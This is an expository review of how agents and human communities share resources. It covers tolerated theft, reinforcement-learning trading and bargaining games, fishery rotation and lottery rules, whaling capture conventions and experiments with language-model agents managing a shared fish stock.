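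Blurton-Jones (1987), in *Tolerated Theft*, used this reasoning to explain why foragers share food. As Jaeggi and Gurven (2018), in *Food-Sharing Models*, describe it, he started from the hawk-dove game and asked who would value the food more. If the food is large, the owner soon has more than enough. If it is also rare, others have probably found none. The owner then does best to play dove and the hungry latecomer to play hawk, so the food can be shared without a fight. But if the owner is much stronger, the owner can easily keep the food, and sharing should not occur.

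Jaeggi and Gurven illustrate the difference in value with the collared peccary, a piglike animal that Ache foragers in Paraguay hunt. They assume each additional gram is worth slightly less to its owner. Someone with a whole peccary then loses the equivalent of 102 kilocalories by giving a kilogram to someone with no food, who gains 6,172. Even an owner with only 6 kilograms left loses 1,378 by giving up another.

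The even split in the apple example is a special case. A holder who lost 1.5 instead of 3 by guarding an apple would give up one apple and keep three. *A marginal model of tolerated theft* (1996) concludes that unequal divisions are more likely than equal ones, and that tolerated theft is most likely in small groups and with medium-sized packets of food.

When food is hard to guard, people also have less reason to get it. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes argues that some foods are so hard to keep from others that they resemble public goods, and that self-interested people will rarely supply such goods just to eat their own share. (Because meat is rival, it counts as a common-pool resource in this report.) Hawkes has proposed that men may hunt large animals partly to show off their ability.

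### Swapping food at a campfire

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) tested whether learning agents would trade without any built-in way to do so. Four agents collect fruit on one side of a map and greens on the other. Each food has two patches, and each patch holds five units a day. An agent can carry any amount, put down half a unit at a time and pick up food from its own square, but it can't take food that another agent is carrying.

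At every step, an agent eats a tenth of a unit of each food it has. It gets a reward of 1 if it eats both kinds and 0.1 if it eats only one, so an agent with plenty of fruit gains a lot from a few greens. Agents also get a reward for collecting new food.

Night falls after 24 steps, and an agent in the dark loses up to 10 per step. The only safe place is around a campfire in the middle of the map. An agent can't collect both foods and get back before dark.

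For about 45,000 training iterations, the agents collected food by day and waited at the fire by night without trading. Then, in four of five runs, they formed two pairs and started swapping food. The partners stood a square apart and each put down half a unit of food. They changed places, picked up what the other had left and went back to repeat the swap. Each pair eventually swapped about 1.5 units of each food per night, close to the practical maximum.

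The gap between partners gives an agent time to take its food back if the other doesn't reciprocate. When Garbus and Pollack tested this by controlling one agent and trying to cheat its partner, the partner always took its food back, even though the risk was small. By their estimate, an agent loses 0.5 in reward if its partner cheats it out of half a unit and gains about 4.5 from a completed swap. Agents were less careful with outsiders, and the researchers stole from seven of the eight pairs.

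In the fifth run, one agent had a patch of greens to itself and two others shared a patch of fruit. The fourth collected both foods and had little reason to trade. At the fire, the agent with the greens put some down for one of the fruit gatherers, then moved away and traded with the other. When the researchers prevented this gift, the first fruit gatherer got in the way of the trade.

Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, except that the agent gives up food to avoid losing a trade rather than to avoid the effort of guarding it. The comparison is only partly right, because food that an agent carries can't be stolen in this game. The agent could have kept all of its food, so what it gave up was closer to a toll for trading undisturbed.

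Agents also gave food away simply because they had too much. In ten further runs, the patches of one food held six units and those of the other held four. Agents with the more plentiful food at first gave away large amounts for nothing, since they would never get to eat it all. Agents with the scarcer food later began to offer some in return. Swaps settled at close to one for one, even though the supplies were three to two, and Garbus and Pollack leave this unexplained. (These results come from six of the ten runs. Toll-like gifts appeared again in three of the other four.)

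Trade also depended on how dangerous the dark was. When the researchers lowered the maximum penalty from 10 to 3, agents stayed out longer to collect both foods themselves. They traded less, and the group earned less in total. With no penalty, agents still dropped surplus food, but others rarely gave anything in return.

### Barter under enforced rules

Fruit Market, a 2022 bartering game by Johanson and colleagues, protects agents much more. Five of its ten players are apple farmers, who always succeed in picking ripe apples but have only a 5 percent chance per step of picking bananas. They get a reward of 8 for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. For the five banana farmers, these numbers are reversed.

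When two agents within four squares of each other make compatible offers, the game swaps the fruit immediately. It gives priority to the most generous offers and moves the smallest amounts that satisfy both sides. For example, if one agent offers two apples for one banana and the other offers one banana for one apple, they swap one for one.

Prices mostly followed scarcity. When apple and banana trees were equally common, agents moved from one-for-one swaps through several other ratios before settling on three for three. With twice as many apple trees, they settled on three apples for two bananas. The rewards didn't force this pattern, since trading at any available price was better for a farmer than eating its own crop. Even at the worst price, an apple farmer gave up three apples, worth 3 to it in total, for a banana worth 8.

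Higher apple prices also led agents to pick slightly more apples. On maps where the two fruits grew in different regions, some agents became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive. But when Johanson and colleagues changed the reward for eating apples instead of the number of trees, the results didn't match what they expected from microeconomics.

Trade depended on several design choices, which the researchers tested by changing them:

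| Change to the game | Effect on trade |
|---|---|
| No penalty for hunger | Almost no trade |
| No penalty for hunger, and farmers can pick only their own crop | Trade appeared, but later |
| An older learning algorithm | No trade |
| Agents drop fruit or give it away instead of making offers | No trade |
| Only exactly matching offers lead to a swap | Trade usually appeared, but prices were erratic |

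In the standard game, an agent that hasn't eaten for 30 steps loses 1 per step until it eats. Agents soon learned to avoid this penalty almost entirely, but it gave them a reason to pick their own crop and carry some spare fruit. Without the penalty, they mostly picked the fruit they liked best and ate it right away, so they had nothing to trade.

Garbus and Pollack's agents did learn to trade by dropping food. They ate slowly, so they usually had some to spare, and they spent every night close to the same partners. Spare food alone wasn't enough, because agents that faced no night penalty also ate slowly but didn't learn to trade.

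Fruit Market rules out theft and makes both sides deliver at once, so agents only have to learn what to offer. In the campfire game, food is safe only while an agent carries it, and agents have to work out for themselves how to exchange it without being robbed.

People can partly secure their property themselves. *Learning to Respect Property by Refashioning Theft into Trade* compares people with software agents tuned to behave like people whose property is protected. The agents' behavior did not match that of people who could steal freely, because the people developed their own property convention.

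Even when trade is secure, the terms can favor one side. In another version of Fruit Market, agents could accept a posted offer directly. Apple farmers stopped making offers and accepted the banana farmers' offers instead. The banana farmers earned almost 1,500 per episode and the apple farmers just over 1,000, although neither role had a built-in advantage.

### Bargaining over a divisible sum

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept even the smallest offer. But people rarely offer less than about a fifth of the sum, and the second player is likely to refuse an offer that low.

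In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008) had learning agents bargain over how to split 10 units. Each agent used a single number as both its offer and the least it would accept. It tried nearby numbers and moved toward those that earned more. Each agent played 3,000 games with its neighbours in a network.

When all 50 agents in a group were learners, their numbers fell to about 0.01. The researchers then replaced 30 percent of the learners with agents that always offered 4.5 and refused anything less. The group's average, including the fixed agents, rose to only 2.9, and 59 percent of games ended in agreement. The fixed agents had much more influence when agents could also drop a neighbour that offered too little and link to one of that neighbour's neighbours. The average then reached 4.45, and agreement rose to 81 percent.

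The near-zero offers are weak evidence that selfish learners bargain each other down. De Jong and colleagues attribute them to the learning method, which lowers agents' offers more easily than it raises them. Each agent is also equally likely to be the proposer or the responder, so if all agents offer and accept the same amount, each receives an average of 5 per game. Even with near-zero offers, they share the money equally over time, much as they would by tossing a coin for an indivisible prize.

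The fair offers came from agents programmed to be fair. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) studied how an equal split might arise without such examples. It built on Young's *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993). In the later model, two agents each demand 30, 50 or 70 percent of a pie. Each gets its demand if the two add up to no more than 100 percent, and otherwise neither gets anything.

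Each agent remembers what its recent opponents demanded and makes the demand that would have earned the most against them, though occasionally it chooses at random. Suppose an agent remembers ten opponents, four of whom demanded 70 percent and six 50. A demand for 50 would have succeeded six times, for an average of 30. A demand for 30 would have succeeded every time, for the same average. If one more of the ten had demanded 70, the agent would do better by demanding 30.

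When the agents are identical, the equal split is the only norm that can last without random choices. But the group can also get stuck with no norm, where agents demand either 70 or 30 percent of the pie. An agent has no reason to demand 50 percent if it has never met another agent that does, because asking for 70 succeeds just as often and brings more. The agents often ask for too much or too little, and in one example they averaged only about a quarter of the pie each. That state lasted more than a billion periods.

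Axtell and colleagues then divided 100 agents into two groups, labeled dark and light. The labels had no effect on what an agent could do, but agents could remember how each group had behaved. In one run, agents split equally within each group, but when the groups met, dark agents demanded 70 and light agents 30. A light agent that asked a dark one for 50 would usually get nothing, so light agents settled for 30, and dark agents had no reason to ask for less than 70. In another run, the dark agents again split equally among themselves, while the light agents fought with one another over the split and yielded to the dark ones.

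Over a long enough time, the equal split is the most likely outcome if agents have long memories, the population is large and random choices are rare. But Axtell and colleagues found that groups left the class-like pattern too rarely to measure how long it lasts, even with ten agents of each type. Groups in that pattern may therefore not reach the equal split in any practical length of time.

The agents in Axtell and colleagues' model could have split the pie equally every time they met, so inequality can persist even when a good is easy to divide. Axtell and colleagues suggest that the model can also cover an indivisible good, such as a bus seat, if each claimant has an equal chance of getting it.

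### Telling a norm from a by-product

Axtell and colleagues define a norm as a pattern that everyone has an interest in following if they expect others to follow it. Under this definition, a sharing norm can be equal or unequal. Agents may each demand half the pie because they expect others to do the same, or a light agent may demand 30 percent because it expects a dark agent to demand 70 percent.

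By contrast, the holder in the apple example gives up two apples because it has plenty and guarding them would take too much from its payoff. It needs no shared idea of a proper division. If guarding an apple reduced its payoff by only 0.5, it would keep all four. Similarly, agents that drop food they will never eat share only as a by-product of having too much.

The campfire swaps are closer to a norm, since each partner leaves its food on the ground only if the other reciprocates. But some of the swaps were habits of a particular pair. When Garbus and Pollack separated the usual partners, some agents traded almost as much with a new partner, while others didn't trade at all.

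In the field, sharing can have several causes at once. Jaeggi and Gurven report that an analysis of 25 studies of human foragers and other primates found effects of similar size for tolerated theft, kinship and reciprocity. Hawkes, however, finds no support among the !Kung, Ache and Hadza for the idea that people share large, unpredictable foods to receive shares later.

Laboratory experiments can follow the change from taking to giving more directly. *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues) found that people hardly shared when foraging returns were steady, but shared increasingly when returns varied with luck. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018), people could also try to take food, and the owner could resist at a loss to both. Many began by taking but shifted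 over time to giving voluntarily and receiving in return, although the instructions hadn't suggested it. Avoiding the losses from resistance would not by itself explain why they stopped taking and started repaying one another.

Neither trading game could test whether learning agents make the same shift, because agents could never take what another was carrying. A test would have to let agents steal at some loss to themselves, then vary how much surplus they have and measure whether they keep sharing when they have little to spare.

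## How human communities divide a commons by shares, rotation, lottery and capture

In the bartering games, nobody owns the trees, and a picked apple belongs entirely to the agent that holds it. People who share a fishery or a forest use many arrangements between these two extremes. A village may let all its members fish but decide who fishes where, or give a family a fishing spot to use and pass on but not sell.

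### Five rights that people can hold separately

Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, divided property in a natural resource into five rights. They then named four kinds of holder by the rights that each has:

| Right | What the holder may do | Authorized user | Claimant | Proprietor | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enter the area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
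| Withdrawal | Take fish, water or wood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Management | Decide how, when and where people harvest, and improve the resource | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusion | Decide who gets access | | | Yes | Yes |
| Alienation | Sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion | | | | Yes |

Salmon fishers in Alaska could sell their permits to one another but had no direct say in the fishery's rules, so they were authorized users. Members of a Turkish lagoon cooperative decided who could fish there and chased off intruders, but they couldn't sell the lagoon, so they were proprietors. Lobster fishers in Ascension Bay, Mexico, could sell their patches of sea floor to other fishers in the bay, so they were owners.

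A community can change one of these rights without changing the others. It can also make good harvesting rules and lose them because it has no right to exclude outsiders. In Valença, Brazil, fishers stopped fighting over an estuary by giving each type of gear its own area and drawing lots for the order in which they used each spot. This worked for decades, as long as no one else wanted to fish there. Then a government loan scheme helped wealthy outsiders buy nylon nets and send in crews. The two sides fought, the rules collapsed, and the fishers overharvested the estuary and eventually abandoned it.

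Anyone with a license could legally fish for lobster along the Maine coast, but fishers from some harbors defended their own grounds by cutting the lines of intruders' traps. Schlager and Ostrom report a comparison of three defended grounds with three neighboring grounds open to outsiders. Fishers on the defended grounds caught 60 percent more lobsters per trap, and the stock was 22 to 50 percent denser, depending on the season. They also earned about $22,900 a year, compared with $16,400 on the open grounds, although the income figures cover only 27 people. The comparison was not randomized, and the shape of the coast affected which harbors could defend their grounds, so excluding outsiders may not explain the whole difference.

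Agents in Harvest have the rights of access and withdrawal, and they can use a tagging beam to exclude others by force. The researchers keep the right of management, because they write the rules. Agents in Fruit Market can sell fruit but not trees.

### Lots and daily turns at Alanya

The fishers of Alanya, on the south coast of Turkey, had a problem much like the robots' at the charging point. Fish migrated past a limited number of good sites, and two boats that set their nets too close together cut off each other's catch. As more boats joined after 1960, the fishers came into severe conflict over the best sites. They spent about 15 years developing a system to settle it, which SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* describes as follows:

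1. Each September, the fishers met in a coffee house and listed the boats that wanted to take part and the named fishing sites, which lay far enough apart to keep the nets from interfering.
2. They drew lots for starting sites. If there were more boats than sites, some fishers drew blanks.
3. Every day until January, each boat moved one site to the east, while the fish migrated west.
4. In January, the fish turned back, and the boats began to move one site to the west each day.

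In 1983, there were 37 boats and 34 sites, which left three boats with a "blank", or no site, each day. If the blanks rotated like the sites, each boat fished every site once in 37 days and had a blank on the other three days. A fisher with a blank could mend nets or fish with a longline instead.

The rule divides access to the sites but sets no limit on what a boat may catch. This suits migratory fish. A fisher who spares a passing school can't expect to find it at the same site later, so owning one site gives little reason to conserve the stock. Protecting the stock would require limiting the catch along the whole migration route, which the fishers of one town could not enforce.

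The lottery also gave the fishers an agreed starting order, which the learners in the Honey-Jar Game lacked. The fishers needed only one draw a year, because the calendar then showed whose turn it was.

### Why a boat would keep to its turn

The agreement had little legal force. The fishers left a copy with the mayor and the local police, but only about half belonged to the cooperative, which had no authority over the rest. Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, argues that the system could last because it was a correlated equilibrium, as when two robots follow a light that assigns them turns. Each fisher did best by going to the assigned site as long as the others went to theirs.

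Whether this is true depends on how much the sites differ and how much a trespasser can catch. Suppose three boats share three sites that yield 12, 6 and 3 a day. If two boats use the same site, each gets a third of its usual yield. A boat that keeps the worst site all season gets 3 a day, so it gains by trespassing on the best site for 4. A lottery without rotation would therefore break down unless someone punished trespassers. With daily rotation, a boat's choices over three days are:

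| What the boat does | Catch over three days |
|---|---|
| Keeps to the rotation | 12 + 6 + 3 = 21 |
| Stays at the best site every day | 12 + 4 + 4 = 20 |
| Trespasses only when its turn at the worst site comes | 12 + 6 + 4 = 22 |

Rotation removes the reason to stay at the best site, because a fisher who stays there gives up a turn at the middling one. Kaivanto adds that such a fisher wrongs a different neighbor each day and loses more goodwill each time. That loss may be serious in a small community where fishers depend on one another in an accident.

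His condition for the full rotation covers only a boat that stays at the best site all season. The boat in the last row is harder to deter because the order never changes, so it wrongs the same neighbor each time and makes fewer enemies. The rotation holds against this boat only if being caught takes away more than the extra catch of 1 it gains by trespassing. At Alanya, fishers noticed a trespasser at once because each site had someone fishing it every day. They dealt with violations in the coffee house, sometimes with threats of violence.

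Kaivanto shows only that the rule could have enforced itself. He notes that nobody has measured how much of its catch a boat keeps when another boat joins it. The system no longer exists, because tourism had displaced fishing at Alanya by 2005.

### Fair lots for gear that stays put

Daily rotation depends on nets that a crew can easily move. In Newfoundland, cod fishers used heavy traps that stayed in one place all season, so they couldn't take turns from day to day. Instead, they held two draws, one for the best places and one for the next best, and each fisher got one place from each draw.

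Eel fishers on the French Mediterranean coast draw numbers, choose a first site in that order and then a second site in reverse order. Suppose four fishers choose among eight sites worth 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1. If they used the same order twice, the first fisher would get sites worth 12 in total and the last would get 6. When they reverse the order for the second choice, the first gets 8 and 1, the last gets 5 and 4, and all four get 9 in total.

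Both communities made a single draw fairer by giving each fisher more than one thing. Their lotteries also had legal backing. Kaivanto suggests that the fishers at Alanya, like shrimp fishers with a similar rotation in India and Sri Lanka, did not need legal backing because rotation itself reduced the temptation to trespass.

### Three rules put to a vote in six villages

Field cases like these can't show how the same people would fare under another rule. Cardenas, Janssen and Bousquet came closer in *Dynamics of Rules and Resources*, with experiments in three Colombian and three Thai villages in 2007. They recruited 360 villagers, most of them lifelong residents, and put them in groups of five. Each group played one of three games, about a forest, a fishery or an irrigation system. Players couldn't talk and saw only the group's total. They earned one to two days' wages.

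After ten rounds without a rule, each group voted for one of three rules and played ten more rounds from a fresh start:

| | Forest | Fishery | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lottery** | Two players chosen at random may cut trees each round | A die decides which of two sites each player may use | Players take water in a random order, which they learn after investing |
| **Rotation** | Two players may cut each round, on a fixed schedule | One site closes for two rounds, then the other | The order of taking water shifts by one place each round |
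| **Individual shares** | Each player may cut up to two trees a round | Each player may use one unit of effort | Each player may take a fifth of the water |

When a rule limited what players could take, an inspector came only if a die showed six. In the forest game, a player who broke the rule by cutting five trees lost them and three more points if caught. Cutting five trees still gained 3.7 points on average, compared with 2 for cutting the legal share, so the penalty alone gave players little reason to comply.

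#### The forest lasted longer

The forest began with 100 trees, and each player could cut up to five per round. One new tree grew for every ten left standing. Without a rule, players cut about four trees each at first and then about three, and half of the forest was gone by the fifth round. With a rule, they cut between two and three each. About three quarters of the trees still stood halfway through, and most groups left 20 to 40 at the end.

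All three rules allow a group to cut at most ten trees per round, with either two players cutting five each or five players cutting two each. A group that cut this maximum every round would have had 77 trees left after ten rounds. The actual number was much lower, so players must have cut many trees illegally, and *Breaking the Elected Rules in a Field Experiment on Forestry Resources* (2012) confirms that they did. Colombian villagers broke the rules more than others, and those who trusted their community more broke them even more often. The paper suggests that the villagers distrusted regulations proposed by outsiders.

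Making the forest last longer didn't necessarily raise a group's income. Over ten rounds, a group that stripped the forest as fast as possible would have collected 119 trees, while one that always followed the rules would have collected 100. The highest possible total was 165. The rules protected trees that would have been valuable mostly after the game ended.

#### The fishery barely changed

In the fishery game, each player chose one of two sites and fished with one or two units of effort, or not at all. At a healthy site, one unit earned 7 tokens and two units earned 8. If the players at a site used five or more units in total, it became depleted, and one unit then earned only 2 tokens and two units only 3. The site recovered only after two rounds in a row with a total effort of at most one unit.

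By the third round, only about 30 to 40 percent of groups still had healthy stocks, both before and after the vote. Effort did not change significantly. The rules kept earnings high for a round or two longer before the stocks collapsed again.

Cardenas and colleagues attribute the lack of recovery to the income that players would have had to give up, but the game's payoffs also allowed a recovery at no loss. Once both sites were depleted, a player earned the same at either one, regardless of how many others were there, so all five could have fished at one site for two rounds while the other recovered. This would have been difficult to arrange because the players weren't allowed to talk.

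The rotation rule arranges that, but it also sends all five players to the same site, which they deplete even if each uses only one unit of effort. If everyone complied and used two units each, a group would have earned 275 tokens over ten rounds, more than the 200 that the most opportunistic group would earn but well below the best possible 382. The individual shares fit this fishery better. If each player used one unit and the group spread over both sites, neither site would collapse and the group would earn 350 tokens.

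The players also had to make the share rule work before the stock collapsed. If the inspector came one time in six, an illegal second unit at a healthy site earned 6.7 on average, less than the 7 from one legal unit. At a depleted site, the illegal unit earned 2.5 on average, more than the 2 from one legal unit. The rule was therefore easier to follow while fish were plentiful than when the stock most needed to recover.

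### When a known turn discourages investment

In the irrigation game, the group had to produce the water before it could divide it. Each player got ten tokens per round and chose how many to invest in the canals. The total investment determined the amount of water, and players then took what they wanted in order from upstream to downstream. If nobody invested, each player kept ten tokens. If all five invested everything, they had 100 units of water, worth 20 tokens to each player if divided equally.

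After the vote, average earnings fell from 17.43 to 15.34 per player per round. Since a player could earn 10 without cooperation, the group lost more than a quarter of what it had gained by cooperating. But the group shared the water far more evenly. Before the vote, the two players furthest upstream took most of it, and afterward the two furthest downstream got much more.

The rules might not have caused the decline in earnings. Contributions often fall over time in experiments like this, and no comparison group played all twenty rounds without a rule.

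*Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* (Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues, 2012) compared three rules for dividing water: rotation, a lottery and individual shares. Groups chose rotation most often, but it reduced their performance. Under rotation, players invested more when they were due to take water first, and then took most of the water themselves. Under the lottery, players invested about as much as they had before the rule, and in roughly equal amounts. Individual shares gave upstream players less opportunity to take more than the rest. None of the rules raised efficiency, but all three made earnings more equal.

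The difference between lottery and rotation probably arose because players knew their positions when they invested under rotation, but not under the lottery. Where extra investment was most productive, five more tokens produced about 20 more units of water. If the first player takes half of this water and the last gets almost none, the first gets back 10 for an investment of 5 and the last loses nearly all of theirs. Under the lottery, each player can expect a fifth of the extra water, or 4 units. That is less than the 5 invested, so a selfish player still wouldn't profit from investing, but the expected loss is small and the same for everyone.

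When users have to maintain a shared resource, a fixed schedule of turns gives everyone but the next in line a reason to leave the work to someone else. Drawing lots for the order after the work is done avoids this. The problem doesn't arise with a resource that appears by itself, such as honey.

The two papers probably use the same sessions. They share three authors, two countries, three rules and a vote after ten rounds, and Cardenas and colleagues leave the comparison of rules to another study. The papers should therefore count as one body of evidence, not two.

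The groups also chose their own rules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of each rule. Members of a group that voted for rotation may, for example, have trusted one another less than members of a group that voted for shares. The experiment in which students harvested tokens from a shared screen is better on this point, because the researchers imposed private plots on some groups and let others vote.

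In a study of farmers who share groundwater, Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026) found that welfare fell under every rule when water was scarce, but recovered faster with quotas. Rotation and monitoring made access fairer over time and losses more stable, but did not end the shortage within a round. The researchers found little evidence that farmers learned within a given rule; how much farmers took depended more on how much water was left when their turn came.

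### Who owns a whale that gets away

Dividing a commons by shares or turns requires people to meet regularly and agree on who belongs to the group. Whalers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often met on the open sea, where no state could enforce a claim, but they still developed rules for deciding who owned a whale.

According to the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, whalers' rules for who owned a whale depended on the species they hunted. British whalers off Greenland hunted right whales, which swim slowly and rarely dive. Under their "fast-fish, loose-fish" rule, a whale belonged to a boat as long as a line held it to that boat. If it broke free, anyone could take it. American whalers hunted sperm whales, which are faster and could drag a small boat under, so staying attached was dangerous. Under the "iron holds the whale" rule, the first boat to harpoon a whale owned it as long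 as the boat kept up the chase.

Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012), in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, tested whether different prey would lead students to invent different rules. The students moved figures around a screen and threw lines at moving circles, each worth a dollar. They played first in pairs and then in groups of six, and could chat between rounds. The instructions didn't mention whales or any rule of capture.

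The circles were indivisible prizes. If *m* players caught the same one, each got only 1/*m*² of its value, so that two players got 25 cents each and wasted 50. Players could also pay double for a colored line, which marked a circle as theirs if it escaped. The two kinds of prey differed in speed and in how hard they were to catch:

| | Right whale | Sperm whale |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a first throw succeeds | 75% | 25% |
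| Chance that a later throw at a live whale succeeds | 90% | 75% |
| Average gain from a first throw with a plain line | 65 cents | 15 cents |
| Average gain from a later throw with a plain line | 80 cents | 65 cents |

The last two rows assume that an escaped whale is free to all and that nobody else joins in. Striking first is almost as good as striking later with right whales, but with sperm whales a player does much better by waiting for someone else to weaken the prey. A rule that rewards the first striker would therefore be more useful for sperm whales.

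The first twelve groups did not develop the two rules as predicted. Three of the six groups with right whales almost stopped throwing lines at a whale that another player had already caught, making about 1.8 such throws per round. The other three fought constantly and made about 8 per round. The six groups with sperm whales made 4.3 per round, and all six made more throws that fit the fast-fish, loose-fish rule than throws that fit the other rule.

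In each of the three peaceful groups, somebody had proposed a rule in the chat, which one player called "first tag first serve". One of these groups also agreed to steal only from a member who kept breaking the rule, and that player eventually stopped. But agreement alone wasn't enough, because players in a later group had proposed the same thing and still fought constantly.

Wilson and colleagues then ran sessions with twelve players each, sorting the players by how often they had struck each other's whales while playing in pairs. The groups of more restrained pairs wasted about 9 throws over six rounds, compared with 29 in the other groups. In five of the six restrained groups, more than 80 percent of the throws that weren't wasted fit the fast-fish, loose-fish rule. The sorting partly explains these results, since players who fought little in pairs could be expected to fight little in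 larger groups.

When the prey changed to sperm whales, wasteful throws increased among the restrained groups as a whole, and significantly in three of the six. The old rule worked less well, as Ellickson's account would predict. Wilson and colleagues suggest that these groups might have been moving toward a new rule. But players did not start marking their whales more often, which is weak support for this suggestion, although they had only about half an hour with the new prey.

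Hardly any players divided their whales or shared the money afterward, even though the game let them send both to one another. The cash from a redeemed whale was easy to divide, but players seem to have found it simpler to agree on who owned the whale than on how to share the proceeds.

### First claims that others can see

A similar rule can assign a place instead of a catch. On Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, each crew chose a spot at the start of the season and hung a large net there between posts driven into the sea floor. No other crew could set a net directly in front of or behind it, because both crews would lose part of their catch. The crew held the spot for the rest of the season, even if it moved elsewhere, and others needed its permission to fish there. Schlager and Ostrom class these fishers as claimants, since they managed their grounds but could not decide who entered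 them.

The first possession rule resembles the light at the charging point, except that the signal is the order in which the users arrive. The second to arrive yields to the first, who claims the resource. As with the light, the rule fails if the two disagree too often about what they saw.

Posts in the sea floor and a line that still holds a whale leave little room for such disagreement. A harpoon in an escaped whale is a weaker sign, because another crew has to find it, recognise it and judge whether its owner is still in pursuit. In one of the whaling sessions, two players saw the same mark on a circle but followed different rules. The player who had marked the circle demanded half of it, and the player who caught it replied that the first player had lost it.

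First possession can be wasteful even when nobody fights. If the first crew to arrive keeps the site for a season, crews have a reason to arrive earlier each time, and they may spend much of the site's value on getting there first. A lottery avoids this race and gives each crew the same chance. But first possession, unlike a lottery, needs no meeting or list of members, which is useful on the open sea.

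### Matching the rule to the resource

How people can divide a commons depends on the resource and its users. They can divide it into shares only if they can measure it. Villagers could take a fifth of the water because the experimenters counted it for them, but the fishers at Alanya could not count the fish in a passing school. People can take turns only if each use ends, as it does when a crew hauls in its net for the day. Daily turns are impractical with a cod trap that stays in place all season. First possession works only if others can see the claim.

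| Rule | What it needs | Where people have used it | Closest test with learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Units or plots that users can measure | Water quotas, private plots on a shared screen | A version of Territory in which each agent starts in its own room |
| Rotation | A use that ends, and an agreed order | Alanya | A common clock in the simulated fishery |
| Lottery | A draw that everyone accepts | Cod and eel traps | A random signal that assigns radio channels |
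| First possession | A claim that others can see | Whaling, Jambudwip | Radio agents that keep a channel once they have used it alone |

Meeting these requirements isn't sufficient. Water can be measured and its users can easily take turns, but rotation still weakened the villagers' incentive to invest. The three ways of dividing trees in the forest game all set the same limit on the total. For a stock that people can use up, that limit may matter more than whether they divide the harvest by shares or by turns. A fishing site or a whale has no harvest to limit in this way, and the main task is to decide who gets the site or the whale.

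The tests with learning agents only partly match the human rules. The fishery clock set no legal order, the radio agents had to follow their procedure, and agents in Territory could break into one another's rooms.

None of these experiments let agents vote on a rule, inspect one another's harvest or sell a right to use the resource. The irrigation game would be useful to try next, because its order of access is easy to change. Researchers could randomly assign learners to either a fixed rotation or a random order drawn after they invest, whereas the village experiments did not assign rules at random. If the agents under rotation learned to invest only when they were due to go first, self-interest would be enough to explain the villagers' response to rotation.

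## Language-model agents on shared resources

The agents in most of the experiments so far started with random moves and learned from reward. A language model starts with a written description of the game, and it can argue or propose rules as well as make moves. In most of the experiments below, its training ends before the game begins, so it adapts only to what its prompt contains, such as the results of earlier rounds.

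Training shapes how a language model plays. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The company behind a model was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's size. Cooperation also changed between generations, falling from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's Flash models. A finding about one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

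The researchers' instructions also affect how agents behave. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that some experiments tell agents to maximise their units, and that a model is likely to recognise a public goods game from its training data. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents bid for a divisible resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. When told to maximise profit in the current round only, they converge on the Nash equilibrium. This shows that the models can work out selfish play, but not that they would choose it without the instruction.

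### GovSim and its shared fishery

Much of this work extends GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in 2024. Agents share a renewable stock, such as the fish in a lake. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, the group discusses the result, and the remaining fish reproduce. The game ends early if too few fish are left.

In a typical version, five agents start with 100 fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100. They can therefore catch 50 a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. For each extra fish an agent takes, the group must catch two fewer the next month to restore the stock, as in the orchard problem with *k* = 2 and *n* = 5.

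*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier experiments in which most groups of agents failed to preserve the stock. Groups using the larger commercial models of the time preserved it more often. Later results vary with the model and the rules, and several researchers have changed the rules to see what helps.

### Laws that the agents write themselves

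In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents turn their proposals into binding laws, which they write as short computer programs. A checker runs each law on a copy of the game and shows the voters its effects. A law that wins a majority stays in force. Laws can cap catches, impose fines, move resources between agents or remove a member, so the agents have the rights of management and exclusion.

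Each agent needs 7 fish per round. It can cover a shortfall from its savings, but if they run out, it leaves the game permanently. Rehm ran eight models five times in each condition. A group counted as surviving if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it had exiled someone.

| Condition | Lowest sustainable catch per round | Fish that five agents need | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
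|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight supply | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, nine more groups out of 40 survived with lawmaking than without it. This gain of 22.5 percentage points is only suggestive, because the p-value was 0.035 for this comparison alone but 0.211 after correction for six tests. Under fatal scarcity, one more group survived with lawmaking.

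When a divisible resource is scarce, agents compete for survival, which can't be divided. If five agents share 28 fish equally, each gets 5.6, and all of them eventually starve. Four agents could live on 7 each, so the lake can support only four of the five. The agents could take turns going hungry only if they had savings to live on.

When Rehm gave groups a treasury of 100 units, enough to cover a shortfall of 7 per round for 14 rounds, survival under fatal scarcity rose to 27.5 percent. Ten of the eleven surviving groups kept all five members. Letting the models reason for longer raised survival by the same amount, but all eleven of those groups survived by removing members.

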